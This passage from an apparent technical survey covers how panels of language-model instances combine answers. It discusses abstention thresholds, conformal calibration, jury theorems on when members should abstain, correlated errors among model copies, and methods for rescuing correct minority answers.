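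More recent results favour thresholds close to unanimity. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that require several steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They drew seven responses per question and tried every threshold from one to seven. They scored each threshold by F1, which combines the share of wrong answers the system withheld with the share of abstentions that were justified. The best threshold was six or seven out of seven for all four models tested.

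An ordinary majority threshold of four out of seven missed most errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it withheld 26% of wrong answers on average over three datasets, while the best threshold withheld 68%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 4% and 55%. But a third of Gemini's abstentions under the best threshold withheld a correct answer, compared with about a quarter under the majority threshold. The results for the best threshold are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose it on the same questions they used to score it. F1 also doesn't measure coverage directly, so an operator who mainly wants answers might still prefer a lower threshold.

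*Conformal calibration* starts from an error rate that the operator is willing to tolerate. Gu and colleagues target the *confident-error rate*, the share of all questions on which the system answers and is wrong. The standard procedure works like this:

1. Run the panel on *n* questions with known answers.
2. For each possible threshold, count the questions on which the system would answer wrongly.
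3. Add one to that count, as a margin for the next question, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result, there and at every higher threshold, is within the tolerated rate.

With 99 labelled questions and a tolerated rate of 10%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong answers. The guarantee holds on average for new questions from the same source, even if the instances' errors are correlated. The rate is a share of all questions, including unanswered ones, so a system that answers half of its questions and has a confident-error rate of 10% gets one in five of its answers wrong.

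In Gu and colleagues' study, a plain majority vote was correct on 82.3% of problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Weighting each vote by a quality score for its reasoning raised accuracy to 87.4%. With the calibrated threshold added, the system abstained on fewer than 5% of the problems and was correct on 90.1% of those it answered. The threshold therefore contributed 2.7 points of the 7.8-point improvement, and the weighting contributed the rest.

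*From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a simpler calibration. Among the thresholds that reach 95% selective accuracy on the labelled questions, it picks the one with the highest coverage. This targets selective accuracy, which users probably care about more, but lacks the formal guarantee.

Some conformal methods can call for an abstention even when all the instances agree. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) ranks the candidate answers by votes, puts "abstain" at the end of the list, and uses calibration to decide how many entries to keep. If ten responses split seven to three between B and C, keeping two entries gives B and C. If all ten say B, keeping two entries gives B and "abstain", so only the unanimous question gets the abstention flag. The flag means that the model is unreliable on the task as a whole and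 gives no information about that particular question.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that comparing abstention methods by selective accuracy is fair only at equal coverage. Otherwise, a system can score higher by answering only the easiest questions.

### Sampling until one answer has a clear lead

A fixed panel spends as much on an easy question as on a hopeless one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, instead draw responses one at a time and decide after each whether to go on. The operator sets a maximum number of responses and a tolerated error rate. The method tracks the gap between the shares of the two most common answers and subtracts a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as responses accumulate. There are three possible outcomes:

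- If the gap minus the margin exceeds a set level, the method draws until the same answer comes up several times in a row, then returns the overall majority.
- If the gap stays unclear but the remaining responses should be enough to settle it, the method draws them all and takes a vote.
- If they would not be enough, it reports that it can't find the majority within its budget. The paper calls this a refusal, though it has nothing to do with harmful requests.

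In the tests on real models, the required level was 0.3. After ten responses, a nine-to-one split would pass but an eight-to-two split would not, so this rule also requires near-unanimity. The second outcome never occurred in the experiments. With two candidate answers, ten responses left and a tolerated error rate of 2%, it would need a gap of about 0.88 after the margin, which would already have triggered the first outcome.

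The BARS guarantee applies to the model's most likely answer, which may not be the correct one. If a question is deceptive, BARS identifies the popular wrong answer with the same confidence as it would a correct one. Even this limited guarantee requires about 2,000 responses when the true gap is 0.4, and about 22,000 when it is 0.2. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, since Liu and colleagues prove that the number of responses any such method needs grows at least with the inverse square of the gap. Their experiments on language models therefore use a version that needs fewer responses but has a narrower margin and no guarantee.

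They ran that version on 80 questions from each of two mathematics sets, with a small Qwen model and at most 16 responses per question:

| | GSM8K | MATH (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of BARS | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Selective accuracy of BARS | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a 16-vote plurality that always answers | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Average responses drawn by BARS | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Unanswered questions that the plurality got right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

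The last row is evidence against the paper's claim that BARS declines questions the model cannot solve. On MATH, the questions BARS declined were harder than the ones it answered, but the plurality was still right on 65% of them. With only 80 questions per set, the confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so the gain in selective accuracy could be due to chance. The reduction in the number of responses is more convincing, but other early-stopping rules in the same test reduced it as much or more and answered every question.

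### Disagreement compared with explicit don't-know answers

Disagreement between instances reveals questions on which the model's guesses vary, even if no instance expresses doubt. In the terms used by Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues, it detects bewilderment. A threshold on disagreement can't detect a question on which every instance makes the same guess. An instance may still recognise such a question as unanswerable and answer "I don't know", if it checks whether it has the information it needs.

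Madhusudhan and colleagues applied a majority rule to ten runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it caught only 17% of the unanswerable questions about images. A single run caught 63% when the prompt told the model to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient before answering. The single run was also more accurate on the answerable questions, at 64% compared with 49% for the vote. On long documents, the single run caught 83% and the vote 69%, and the single run was again more accurate, though only slightly. One explanation for the vote's poor result on images is that all ten instances saw the same damaged image and filled the gap in the same way.

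Explicit abstention also misses some cases where the model should abstain. In another test, a single run of the same model, with a prompt that stressed the consequences of errors, abstained on 78.5% of the image questions whose wording asked for something impossible, but on only 26.2% of those where the researchers had masked or cropped the relevant part of the image. With documents, it detected missing evidence 86.4% of the time and contradictory evidence 37.6% of the time. The model seems to answer whenever the remaining evidence looks usable, and to abstain only if a gap is obvious.

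For factual questions that have answers, abstaining when answers disagree often works better than inviting the model to say "I don't know". Madhwal and colleagues asked each question once directly and once broken into sub-questions, and had the system abstain if the two final answers differed, which is a two-out-of-two threshold with varied prompts. They compared this with a prompt that invited "I don't know" and included 15 worked examples, four of which showed the model declining questions it had previously got wrong. With GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, their hardest dataset, the disagreement method scored an F1 of 0.66 and the "I don't know" prompt 0.27. On the CRAG dataset, the prompt scored higher, 0.60 to 0.53, because GPT-5.1 more often gave the same wrong answer both times. People had checked the sub-questions in advance, which probably helped the disagreement method.

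When GPT-5.1's two answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of cases. A tie-break would usually have produced an error, so abstaining was the better choice. But in 18% of cases, the direct answer was right and the system withheld it.

Raising a vote threshold also has much more predictable effects than telling a model how confident it must be before it answers. A higher vote threshold never increases coverage. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, however, prompts that set a 75% confidence threshold produced abstention rates of 24%, 35% or 10%, depending on the phrasing. A prompt that allowed the model to abstain without setting a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

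A system can use both signals and abstain if either one indicates doubt. Madhwal and colleagues combined the disagreement rule with a follow-up question that asked the model whether it was sure. On CRAG, the combination scored 0.75, against 0.66 for the follow-up question alone and 0.53 for disagreement alone. On Bamboogle, an easier set, the combination scored 0.67, below the 0.73 for disagreement alone, because the follow-up question caused too many correct answers to be withheld.

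## What jury theorems say about letting members abstain

Whether a system should protect abstentions depends partly on whether a group decides better when some members stay silent. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about groups voting on a question with a correct answer, give exact conditions under which it does. These theorems were mostly developed with human voters in mind, and some of their assumptions fail for language models, especially for copies of the same model.

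### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that:

- there are two options, one of which is correct;
- every member votes, and the majority wins;
- every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half;
- the members' errors are independent.

The majority is then more likely to be right the larger the group is (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the more surely the weighted side comes up in most of them. If *p* is below one half, the same arithmetic makes a larger group worse:

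| Chance that each member is right | 1 member | 5 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 98% |

Condorcet's theorem does not allow for abstention. Members have little reason to abstain when they are all equally competent and independent, but that changes when some are more competent than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), differences in competence are the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better.

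### When weak members should stay silent

Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and four others are right 55% of the time. If the strong member is right, the majority is right as long as at least two of the other four are too, which happens 75.9% of the time. If the strong member is wrong, at least three of the four must be right, which happens 39.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right in

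0.9 × 75.9% + 0.1 × 39.1% ≈ 72%

of cases. If the four weak members abstain, the strong one decides alone and the group is right 90% of the time. A majority vote would need about 160 independent members at 55% to do as well.

The weak members do harm here only because their votes count as much as the strong member's. Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how much each vote should count. If the members are independent, the best possible rule gives each vote the weight

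w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is the logarithm of the member's odds of being right. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If both options are equally likely at the outset, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by p / (1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. The four weak members together have a weight of 0.80, so they can't outvote the strong one. That would take eleven weak members who all agreed. A member who is right 50% of the time has a weight of ln 1 = 0, which has the same effect as abstaining. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the rule counts the vote as evidence for the other option.

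When votes are weighted correctly, abstentions never make the group more accurate, and they can make it less accurate if the missing votes would have settled a close result. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example in which two strong members have a weight of 1/3 each, three weak members have 1/9 each, and the group is more accurate than an expert alone. If the strong members are right 90% of the time and the weak ones 60%, for instance, equal votes give an accuracy of 87.7%. If the weak members abstain and a coin toss settles any disagreement between the strong ones, accuracy rises to 90%. The weighted vote reaches 92.7%, because the weak members break the ties.

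Abstention is therefore a crude substitute for weighting, useful when nobody knows the weights, which is usually the case. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that an optimal rule is guaranteed only if the members' competences are known, and that no rule is as clearly best when they have to be estimated from past results. The next section covers weighting rules that researchers have tried on language models.

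### Why a voter with an opinion may still abstain

In the example above, the weak members would have to know that they are weak. A well-known argument from political economy shows that they may do better to abstain even if they are fairly sure of the answer. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996) describes an election between the status quo and an alternative. Everyone wants the alternative if its cost is low, and otherwise the status quo. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others know only that there is a 90% chance it is high.

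An uninformed voter would naturally support the status quo. But a vote matters only if it changes the outcome, so the voter should ask when that could happen:

1. Suppose all the other uninformed voters support the status quo. The outcome can be close only if someone voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only if the cost is low. So whenever this voter's ballot matters, the alternative is the better choice.
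2. The uninformed voters can't all switch to the alternative, though. By the same reasoning, each of them would then want to vote for the status quo.
3. Suppose instead that the other uninformed voters all abstain. One more vote can now change the outcome only if there is exactly one informed voter, and only by contradicting that voter and forcing a tie. The uninformed voter can do nothing but harm, and should abstain.

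For example, in a group of one informed and two uninformed voters, if everyone votes their own opinion, the group is wrong whenever the cost is low, which is 10% of the time. If the uninformed voters abstain, the group is always right.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model adds partisans, who vote for one side whatever the facts. Just enough uninformed voters support the side with fewer partisans to cancel the imbalance, and the other uninformed voters abstain. In their illustration, 36% of the electorate always supports one side, 28% always supports the other, and 36% is independent. If a tenth of the independents are informed, about 24% of the electorate abstains. In a large electorate, the outcome is almost certain to be the one that fully informed voters would have chosen.

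Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment*, corrected an error in the proof, but the result still holds. It also seems to describe real behaviour. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, participants did not adjust fully, but turnout and decision quality closely followed the predictions.

When a language model instance should abstain depends on how the answers are combined. An instance that is 90% sure should usually answer if it is working alone, but should abstain if it is in a panel that takes an unweighted vote and has a better-informed member. Developers normally prompt each instance as if it were alone, so it has no reason to treat the two cases differently. The argument also requires some members to know more than others. That could be true if instances search different documents or use different tools, but ten copies with the same prompt have no better-informed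 member to defer to.

### Members who learn when to abstain

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, asks what happens if members start out ignorant of their own competence and learn it from experience. The model has two options, as in Condorcet's theorem, and works as follows:

1. Each member *i* has a fixed probability *p_i* of being right on a certain kind of question, but doesn't know what it is.
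2. The members answer *T* − 1 practice questions and find out each time whether they were right. A member's belief about *p_i* takes the form of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts, α and β. Each right answer adds one to α and each wrong answer adds one to β.
3. A member's confidence is the probability, according to this belief, that *p_i* is above one half.
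4. On the final question, members vote only if their confidence exceeds a gate, τ. The others abstain, and the majority of the votes cast decides.

For example, suppose a member starts with α = β = 1, which treats all competences as equally likely, and then gets three practice questions right and two wrong. This raises α to 4 and β to 3, and the member's confidence is now about 66%. The member votes if the gate is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75.

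Karge then derives a minimum for the group's chance of success. If *q_i* is the probability that member *i* passes the gate,

P(majority correct) ≥ 1 − exp( − [Σ (2p_i − 1) q_i]² / (2 Σ [(T − 1)(2p_i − 1)² + 4]) )

The sum in the numerator is the correct option's expected lead in votes, and the formula applies only if this sum is positive. A member who is right half the time adds nothing to the sum, and one who is right less often reduces it, but only to the extent that the gate lets that member vote.

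In Karge's simulations, half of the members are strong and right 75% of the time, and the other half are weak and right 35% of the time. With 19 practice questions and a gate of 0.5, a member votes only after getting at least ten right. Strong members do so 99% of the time and weak ones 9%. A direct calculation from these settings gives a group of 50 about a 73% chance of being right if everyone votes and about 99% with the gate. In the simulations, gated groups also beat groups in which every member was right 55% of the time, even when Karge gave the strong members pessimistic starting beliefs and the weak ones optimistic beliefs.

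A gate can also be too strict. With the gate set at 0.999, a member needs 17 right answers out of 19 to pass, and even the strong members pass only 11% of the time. So few members vote that often the result is a tie or nobody votes. Overall, the group is right about 70% of the time, slightly less than with no gate.

The success rate guaranteed by the formula is far lower than the rate in the simulations. For the group of 50 with a gate of 0.5, the formula guarantees only 17%, and a guarantee of 95% would require nearly 800 members. More practice helps members judge themselves, but it can also weaken the guarantee because *T* appears in the denominator.

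Karge also bounds the probability of a *collective hallucination*, in which the group accepts a false claim. The bound is the exponential term from the formula above, since the model makes members equally reliable on true and false claims. For the same group of 50, the bound is 83%, while the actual probability is about 1%. Both formulas are more useful as proof that the gate works in principle than as estimates for a real system. Karge proves that accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, provided that average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and that competent members always have some minimum chance of voting.

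Karge assumes independent members throughout, and leaves correlated members and tests on language models to future work. Members in the model also abstain because of their past record, regardless of the final question, whereas an AI instance that answers "I don't know" is normally reacting to the question it was asked.

### When abstention defeats the better answer

Abstention helps in these models because the people most likely to be wrong are the ones who abstain. If people abstain for other reasons, Condorcet's conclusion can fail. In *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Ghalme and Meir (2024) study people who vote only if the cost of voting is below their estimate of the chance that their vote will decide the outcome.

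In a large electorate, one vote has a tiny chance of deciding the result. If voters estimate that chance correctly, only those for whom voting is no burden turn out, and the side with more such supporters wins, even if most people prefer the other. If voters overestimate their influence when a close result is likely, more of them turn out, but the election can settle near a tie. A wider expected margin would keep people who find voting more of a burden at home, and their votes may have created that margin. The better option can then have a real chance of losing however large the electorate is. In a revised analysis, *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) finds a sharp threshold. On one side of it, the more popular option wins almost surely in a large electorate, and on the other, the two options win equally often.

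Model instances don't decide whether voting is worth the effort, but a panel of them can lose correct votes in a similar way. Suppose 60% of instances would reach the right answer and 40% the same wrong one, and the right answer takes more reasoning. If a length limit cuts off half the instances heading for the right answer, 30% of the panel votes for it and 40% for the wrong one. A larger panel then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Refusals would have the same effect if instances that understood a question better were more likely to refuse it.

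### Copies of one model

A gate like Karge's cannot improve a panel of copies, because none of the copies is weaker than the others. They all have the same competence, and any differences between their records are luck. If each copy is right 35% of the time, about 9% of them would pass the gate in Karge's simulations by luck on the practice questions, but they would still be right only 35% of the time on the next question. An operator can use a track record to decide whether to use the model for a certain kind of question, but not to choose which copies to trust.

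The copies are not independent in Condorcet's sense either, because they share their training as well as their prompt. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if something influences all of them, such as a misleading witness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that such shared influence is normal in a courtroom, where all the jurors see the same evidence.

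The encyclopedia presents a theorem that allows for this. It treats votes as independent once the shared circumstances are fixed, and lets those circumstances help in some cases and mislead in others. Larger groups still do better, as long as circumstances that help to a given degree are more likely than circumstances that mislead to the same degree. But the group's accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

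This fits copies of a model well, because once the question and the prompt are fixed, each run is a separate random draw with the same chance of being right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on average, on questions with two options. If it has a 60% chance on every question, the majority vote of a large panel is almost always right. If it has a 90% chance on six questions out of ten and a 15% chance on the other four, the average is still 60%, but a large panel gets the six right and the four wrong, which is no better than a single run does on average.

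Abstention can rescue some of those four questions if it tracks doubt about the particular question, and the way it does so matters. Let *p* be the chance that an instance would answer correctly if forced to, and let *r* and *s* be the chances that it abstains when its answer would have been right and wrong. If the system drops abstentions, a large panel returns the right answer when

p (1 − r) > (1 − p)(1 − s)

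Suppose *p* is 40%. If half of the instances that would have been wrong abstain and all the others answer, 40% of the panel votes for the right answer and 30% for the wrong one, so the right answer wins. But if half of all the instances abstain regardless of what they would have said, the shares are 20% and 30%, and the wrong answer still wins.

In the second case, abstentions show that the question is difficult. A rule can use this information if it keeps abstentions in the denominator or lets "don't know" win, but not if it drops them. Abstentions by copies are probably often of this kind, since Ling and colleagues found that models tend to abstain repeatedly on the same problems. The doubt (or the bias) then depends mostly on the problem and does little to distinguish good runs from bad ones.

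### How much different models help

Using different models should restore some independence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated samples of one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the repeated samples and 0.42 among the different models, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. When each group had three answers, the different models were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the repeated samples.

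A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* members with an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten samples with a correlation of 0.80 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and adding more samples can't raise that above 1.25. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models acting as judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

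Diversity doesn't help if it brings in weak members, and the problem in the example of the 90% member and the 55% members also occurs with real models. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote was, on average, ten points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier mix.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can do so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the share of false claims that both accept is

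p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two models each have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated partner has an error rate of 25%, the share is 9.5%, and most of the gain is lost. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families also lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

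### The ceiling from shared failures

Chen uses β for the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Any rule that returns one of the members' answers can therefore be correct on at most 1 − β of the questions. This applies to every kind of vote, including optimally weighted ones, and to a judge that always picks the best candidate. A synthesis can exceed this limit because it may contain an answer that no member gave.

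Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but only the mathematics test used all 67.

| Test | Questions | All models wrong | Ceiling | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | 100% | 84.6% |
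| Graduate-level science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 87.3% | 77% |

These estimates rest on few shared failures, and the 95% confidence interval for mathematics runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The contrast between the two science tests is still informative, because the 79 free-response questions came from the same set as the multiple-choice ones and Chen removed only the answer options. With four options and 52 models, at least one model will nearly always choose the right letter, even by guessing. The perfect ceiling on multiple-choice questions therefore partly reflects lucky guesses, which a combining rule would have little basis for selecting.

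Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. On the mathematics test, a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, less than half of the actual rate. All models seem to fail on certain problems, and adding members can't bring β below the share of such problems. An operator has to measure β directly, on questions with known answers.

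On these questions, an abstention is the best output that a vote or a selecting judge can produce. The system will abstain only if some members express doubt and the rule acts on it, or if the members' wrong answers differ so much that none reaches the vote threshold. Neither happens when all the members confidently give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that can detect some of these cases without labelled answers. The system also asks each model about the opposite claim, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" alongside "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both, they must share an error, and the system could abstain even though neither model expressed doubt. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases,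 both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent and looked the same as agreement on the truth.

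## What happens to a minority answer that may be right

A dissenting instance, unlike one that abstains, gives the system another answer it could return. A plurality vote discards that answer whether it is right or wrong. How much accuracy the system loses by discarding it depends on how often the minority is right and on whether the system can observe anything that distinguishes those cases from the rest.

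### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,754 questions from six public tests. The models answered separately, read one another's answers over two rounds of debate, and then voted. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). The majority vote was correct on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the correct side in every split would have raised this to 84.3%.

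Dissenters were right in 14.0% of the splits on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and in 47.0% on CommonsenseQA. A two-to-one majority on CommonsenseQA was therefore right at most 53% of the time. These figures cover only dissent that survived the debate. If an instance started with the right answer and gave it up, the question is counted as unanimous. He and colleagues also count the majority as right in all the other 511 splits, which probably overstates its accuracy, since both sides can be wrong on a multiple-choice question.

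When one model is run repeatedly and the majority answer is wrong, often none of the runs gives the correct answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and drew 16 responses per question from each model. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

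### Questions on which voting does harm

*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the study mentioned earlier in which voting lowered accuracy on most problems, used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna drew 64 responses to each question from each of two older small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. He developed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and registered the hypotheses publicly before testing them on the other 151. A question *backfires* if a vote over the 64 responses has lower expected accuracy than one response picked at random.

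Voting backfired on 56.6% of the 198 questions with Qwen and 65.7% with Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% with Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% with Llama, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, voting lowers accuracy on that question by nearly 20 points. If it gives the right answer 45% of the time and every other answer less often, voting raises accuracy by nearly 55 points.

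The high rates are therefore roughly what we would expect from models that are right in only about a third of their responses. They are weak evidence about current frontier models, which answer most of these questions correctly. But the same thing should happen to any model on questions that are hard enough for it.

A system that knew the best number of votes for each question could have gained a lot. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain at 10 to 14 points over a single response. He found no cheap signal that would deliver it:

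- *Agreement.* One rule accepted the leading answer if at least six of the first eight responses gave it, and otherwise held the full vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of simply voting every time. Where Llama's responses agreed most, the leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time.
- *Confidence.* When a Qwen response dissented, the model typically gave the letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter. On any one question, right responses were no more confident than wrong ones. Presumably the written reasoning has already settled the matter by the time the model reaches the letter.

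### Weighting models by how often they agree with the others

Some rules use other evidence. The *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec and colleagues introduced for human crowds in 2017, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65% of a group answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group expects 75% to do so. "No" gets 35% of the answers instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule returns "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect many others to get it wrong, which helps keep the predicted share of "yes" above the actual share.

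Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea to panels of different models. They don't ask the models for predictions. They estimate them from how often the models' answers have coincided over many questions, which requires no answer key. In this form the rule did worse than a majority vote, so they reversed it. Their *inverse surprising popularity* rule returns the option *s* with the largest

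advantage(s) = votes for s − Σ_i [1/(N−1)] Σ_{j≠i} [1/(K−1)] Σ_{a≠a_j} P(model i says s | model j says a)

where *N* is the number of models, *K* is the number of options and *a_j* is the answer that model *j* actually gave. The part after the minus sign is a prediction of how many votes *s* would get, based on the answers that the models did not give.

With two options in random order, the formula simplifies to a weighted vote. Each model's weight is one plus its average correlation with the other models. In the version that failed, the weight is one minus that correlation, which gives the best models less weight. For example, if four of nine models are always right and the other five guess, each strong model correlates perfectly with three of the other eight and not at all with the guessers, so its weight is 1 + 3/8 = 1.375. Each guesser has a weight of 1. If all five guessers pick the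 wrong answer, they win a plain vote 5 to 4 but lose the weighted vote 5.5 to 5.

Under the simplified formula, all the weights lie between 1 and 2 as long as no two models' answers are negatively correlated, so a lone dissenter can never beat two others. The rule would not have let any dissenter win in a two-option version of He and colleagues' splits. It also gives more weight to models that agree, whatever the reason, so several close relatives of one weak model would raise one another's weights. For repeated runs of a single model, all the weights are equal and the result is an ordinary vote.

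The gains in practice were small. With four fairly strong models, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose from 89.32% to 90.01%, still below the 91.02% that the best of the four scored alone. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.23% to 18.66%. Ai and colleagues reached 24.79% on those questions by using the same agreement data to estimate each model's accuracy and then applying the optimal weights from the previous section.

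Ai and colleagues think the original rule failed because models lack the systematic biases of human crowds. Another likely reason is that the predictions were estimated from averages over many questions. Unlike a person's prediction, such an estimate can't reflect that a particular question will mislead most people.

### A worked example: ten votes against six

Delegation uses information about the question at hand. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 responses per question from a small Qwen model and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group backs the answer that most of its responses gave, but it can pass part of its vote to other groups:

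1. The more a group's eight responses agree, the larger the share of its vote it keeps for its own answer.
2. It passes the rest to other groups, mostly to those whose written reasoning resembles its own.
3. Those groups treat the votes they receive in the same way, and this continues until every vote has settled on an answer.

On one philosophy question, ten groups backed the wrong answer, D, and six backed the right one, I. The groups behaved like this on average:

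| | Ten groups for D | Six groups for I |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its vote that a group keeps | 28.7% | 32.7% |
| Share of the rest that goes to the other side | 53.4% | 48.1% |

In the first pass, 2.87 votes settle on answer D and 1.96 on answer I. The D groups transfer their other 7.13 votes, 3.81 of them to I groups, while only 1.94 votes move from I groups to D groups. The six I groups then hold 5.90 unsettled votes and the ten D groups hold 5.27. When the step is repeated, answer I takes the lead on the fifth pass and wins by about 8.2 to 7.8. With each group's own figures instead of the averages, answer I won by 8.94 to 7.06.

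The groups that answered D lost because they had reached that answer by unrelated arguments. Their reasoning was more similar to that of the groups that answered I than to each other's.

Sakai and colleagues also derived a formula for when this happens. If *k* of *n* groups form the majority A and *m* form the minority B, the minority wins when

n (r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

Here *λ* is the share of delegated votes that crosses to the other side, and *r* is the ratio of delegated votes to votes kept. In the example the left side is about 5.4 and the right side is 4. The result was fragile, since D would have won if the I groups had sent 52% of their delegated votes across instead of 48%. But a large and confident majority is safe. Twelve groups can't lose to four if the twelve keep at least two thirds of their votes.

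On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Excluding questions with a lopsided vote, it corrected 366 majority errors and introduced 185 new ones. The new errors occur because the rule assumes that the side with more consistent responses is more likely to be right. On one engineering question, for example, the model was more consistent about the wrong answer. Sakai and colleagues found no reliable way to detect such questions in advance. They also tested only one small model, at a higher temperature than most operators would choose.

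### Overruling the majority on specific evidence

He and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to decide when to overrule a two-to-one vote. The decisions are based on 22 features of the debate, such as how many models changed sides and whether the dissenter brought new arguments. The program overruled the majority 48 times, rightly in 39 cases and wrongly in nine, for a net gain of 1.71% of all questions.

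A GPT-4o judge that read the full debates did worse. It rescued 70 correct dissenters but also overturned 94 correct majorities, for a net loss of 1.37%. Always siding with the dissenter would have lost 19.16%. A rule for rescuing minorities evidently needs to act rarely, because most dissenters are wrong. But because the trained program acted rarely, it left 136 of the 175 correct dissenters outvoted.

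The gain of 1.71% is also somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test using the same predictions they scored. With the best single cut-off for all six tests, the gain was 1.08%. Eight of the 22 features came from GPT-4o, but removing them lowered performance by only 0.29 points. Most of the information came from the record of who changed sides and who endorsed whom.

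*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. On school mathematics, an ordinary LLM judge picked the right answer in 6.70% of these cases. A method that examined only the steps where the solutions diverged picked it in 65.35%, and it stayed correct in 97.28% of the cases where the majority was right. On competition problems the gap was much smaller, with 72.73% for the judge and 81.82% for the other method.

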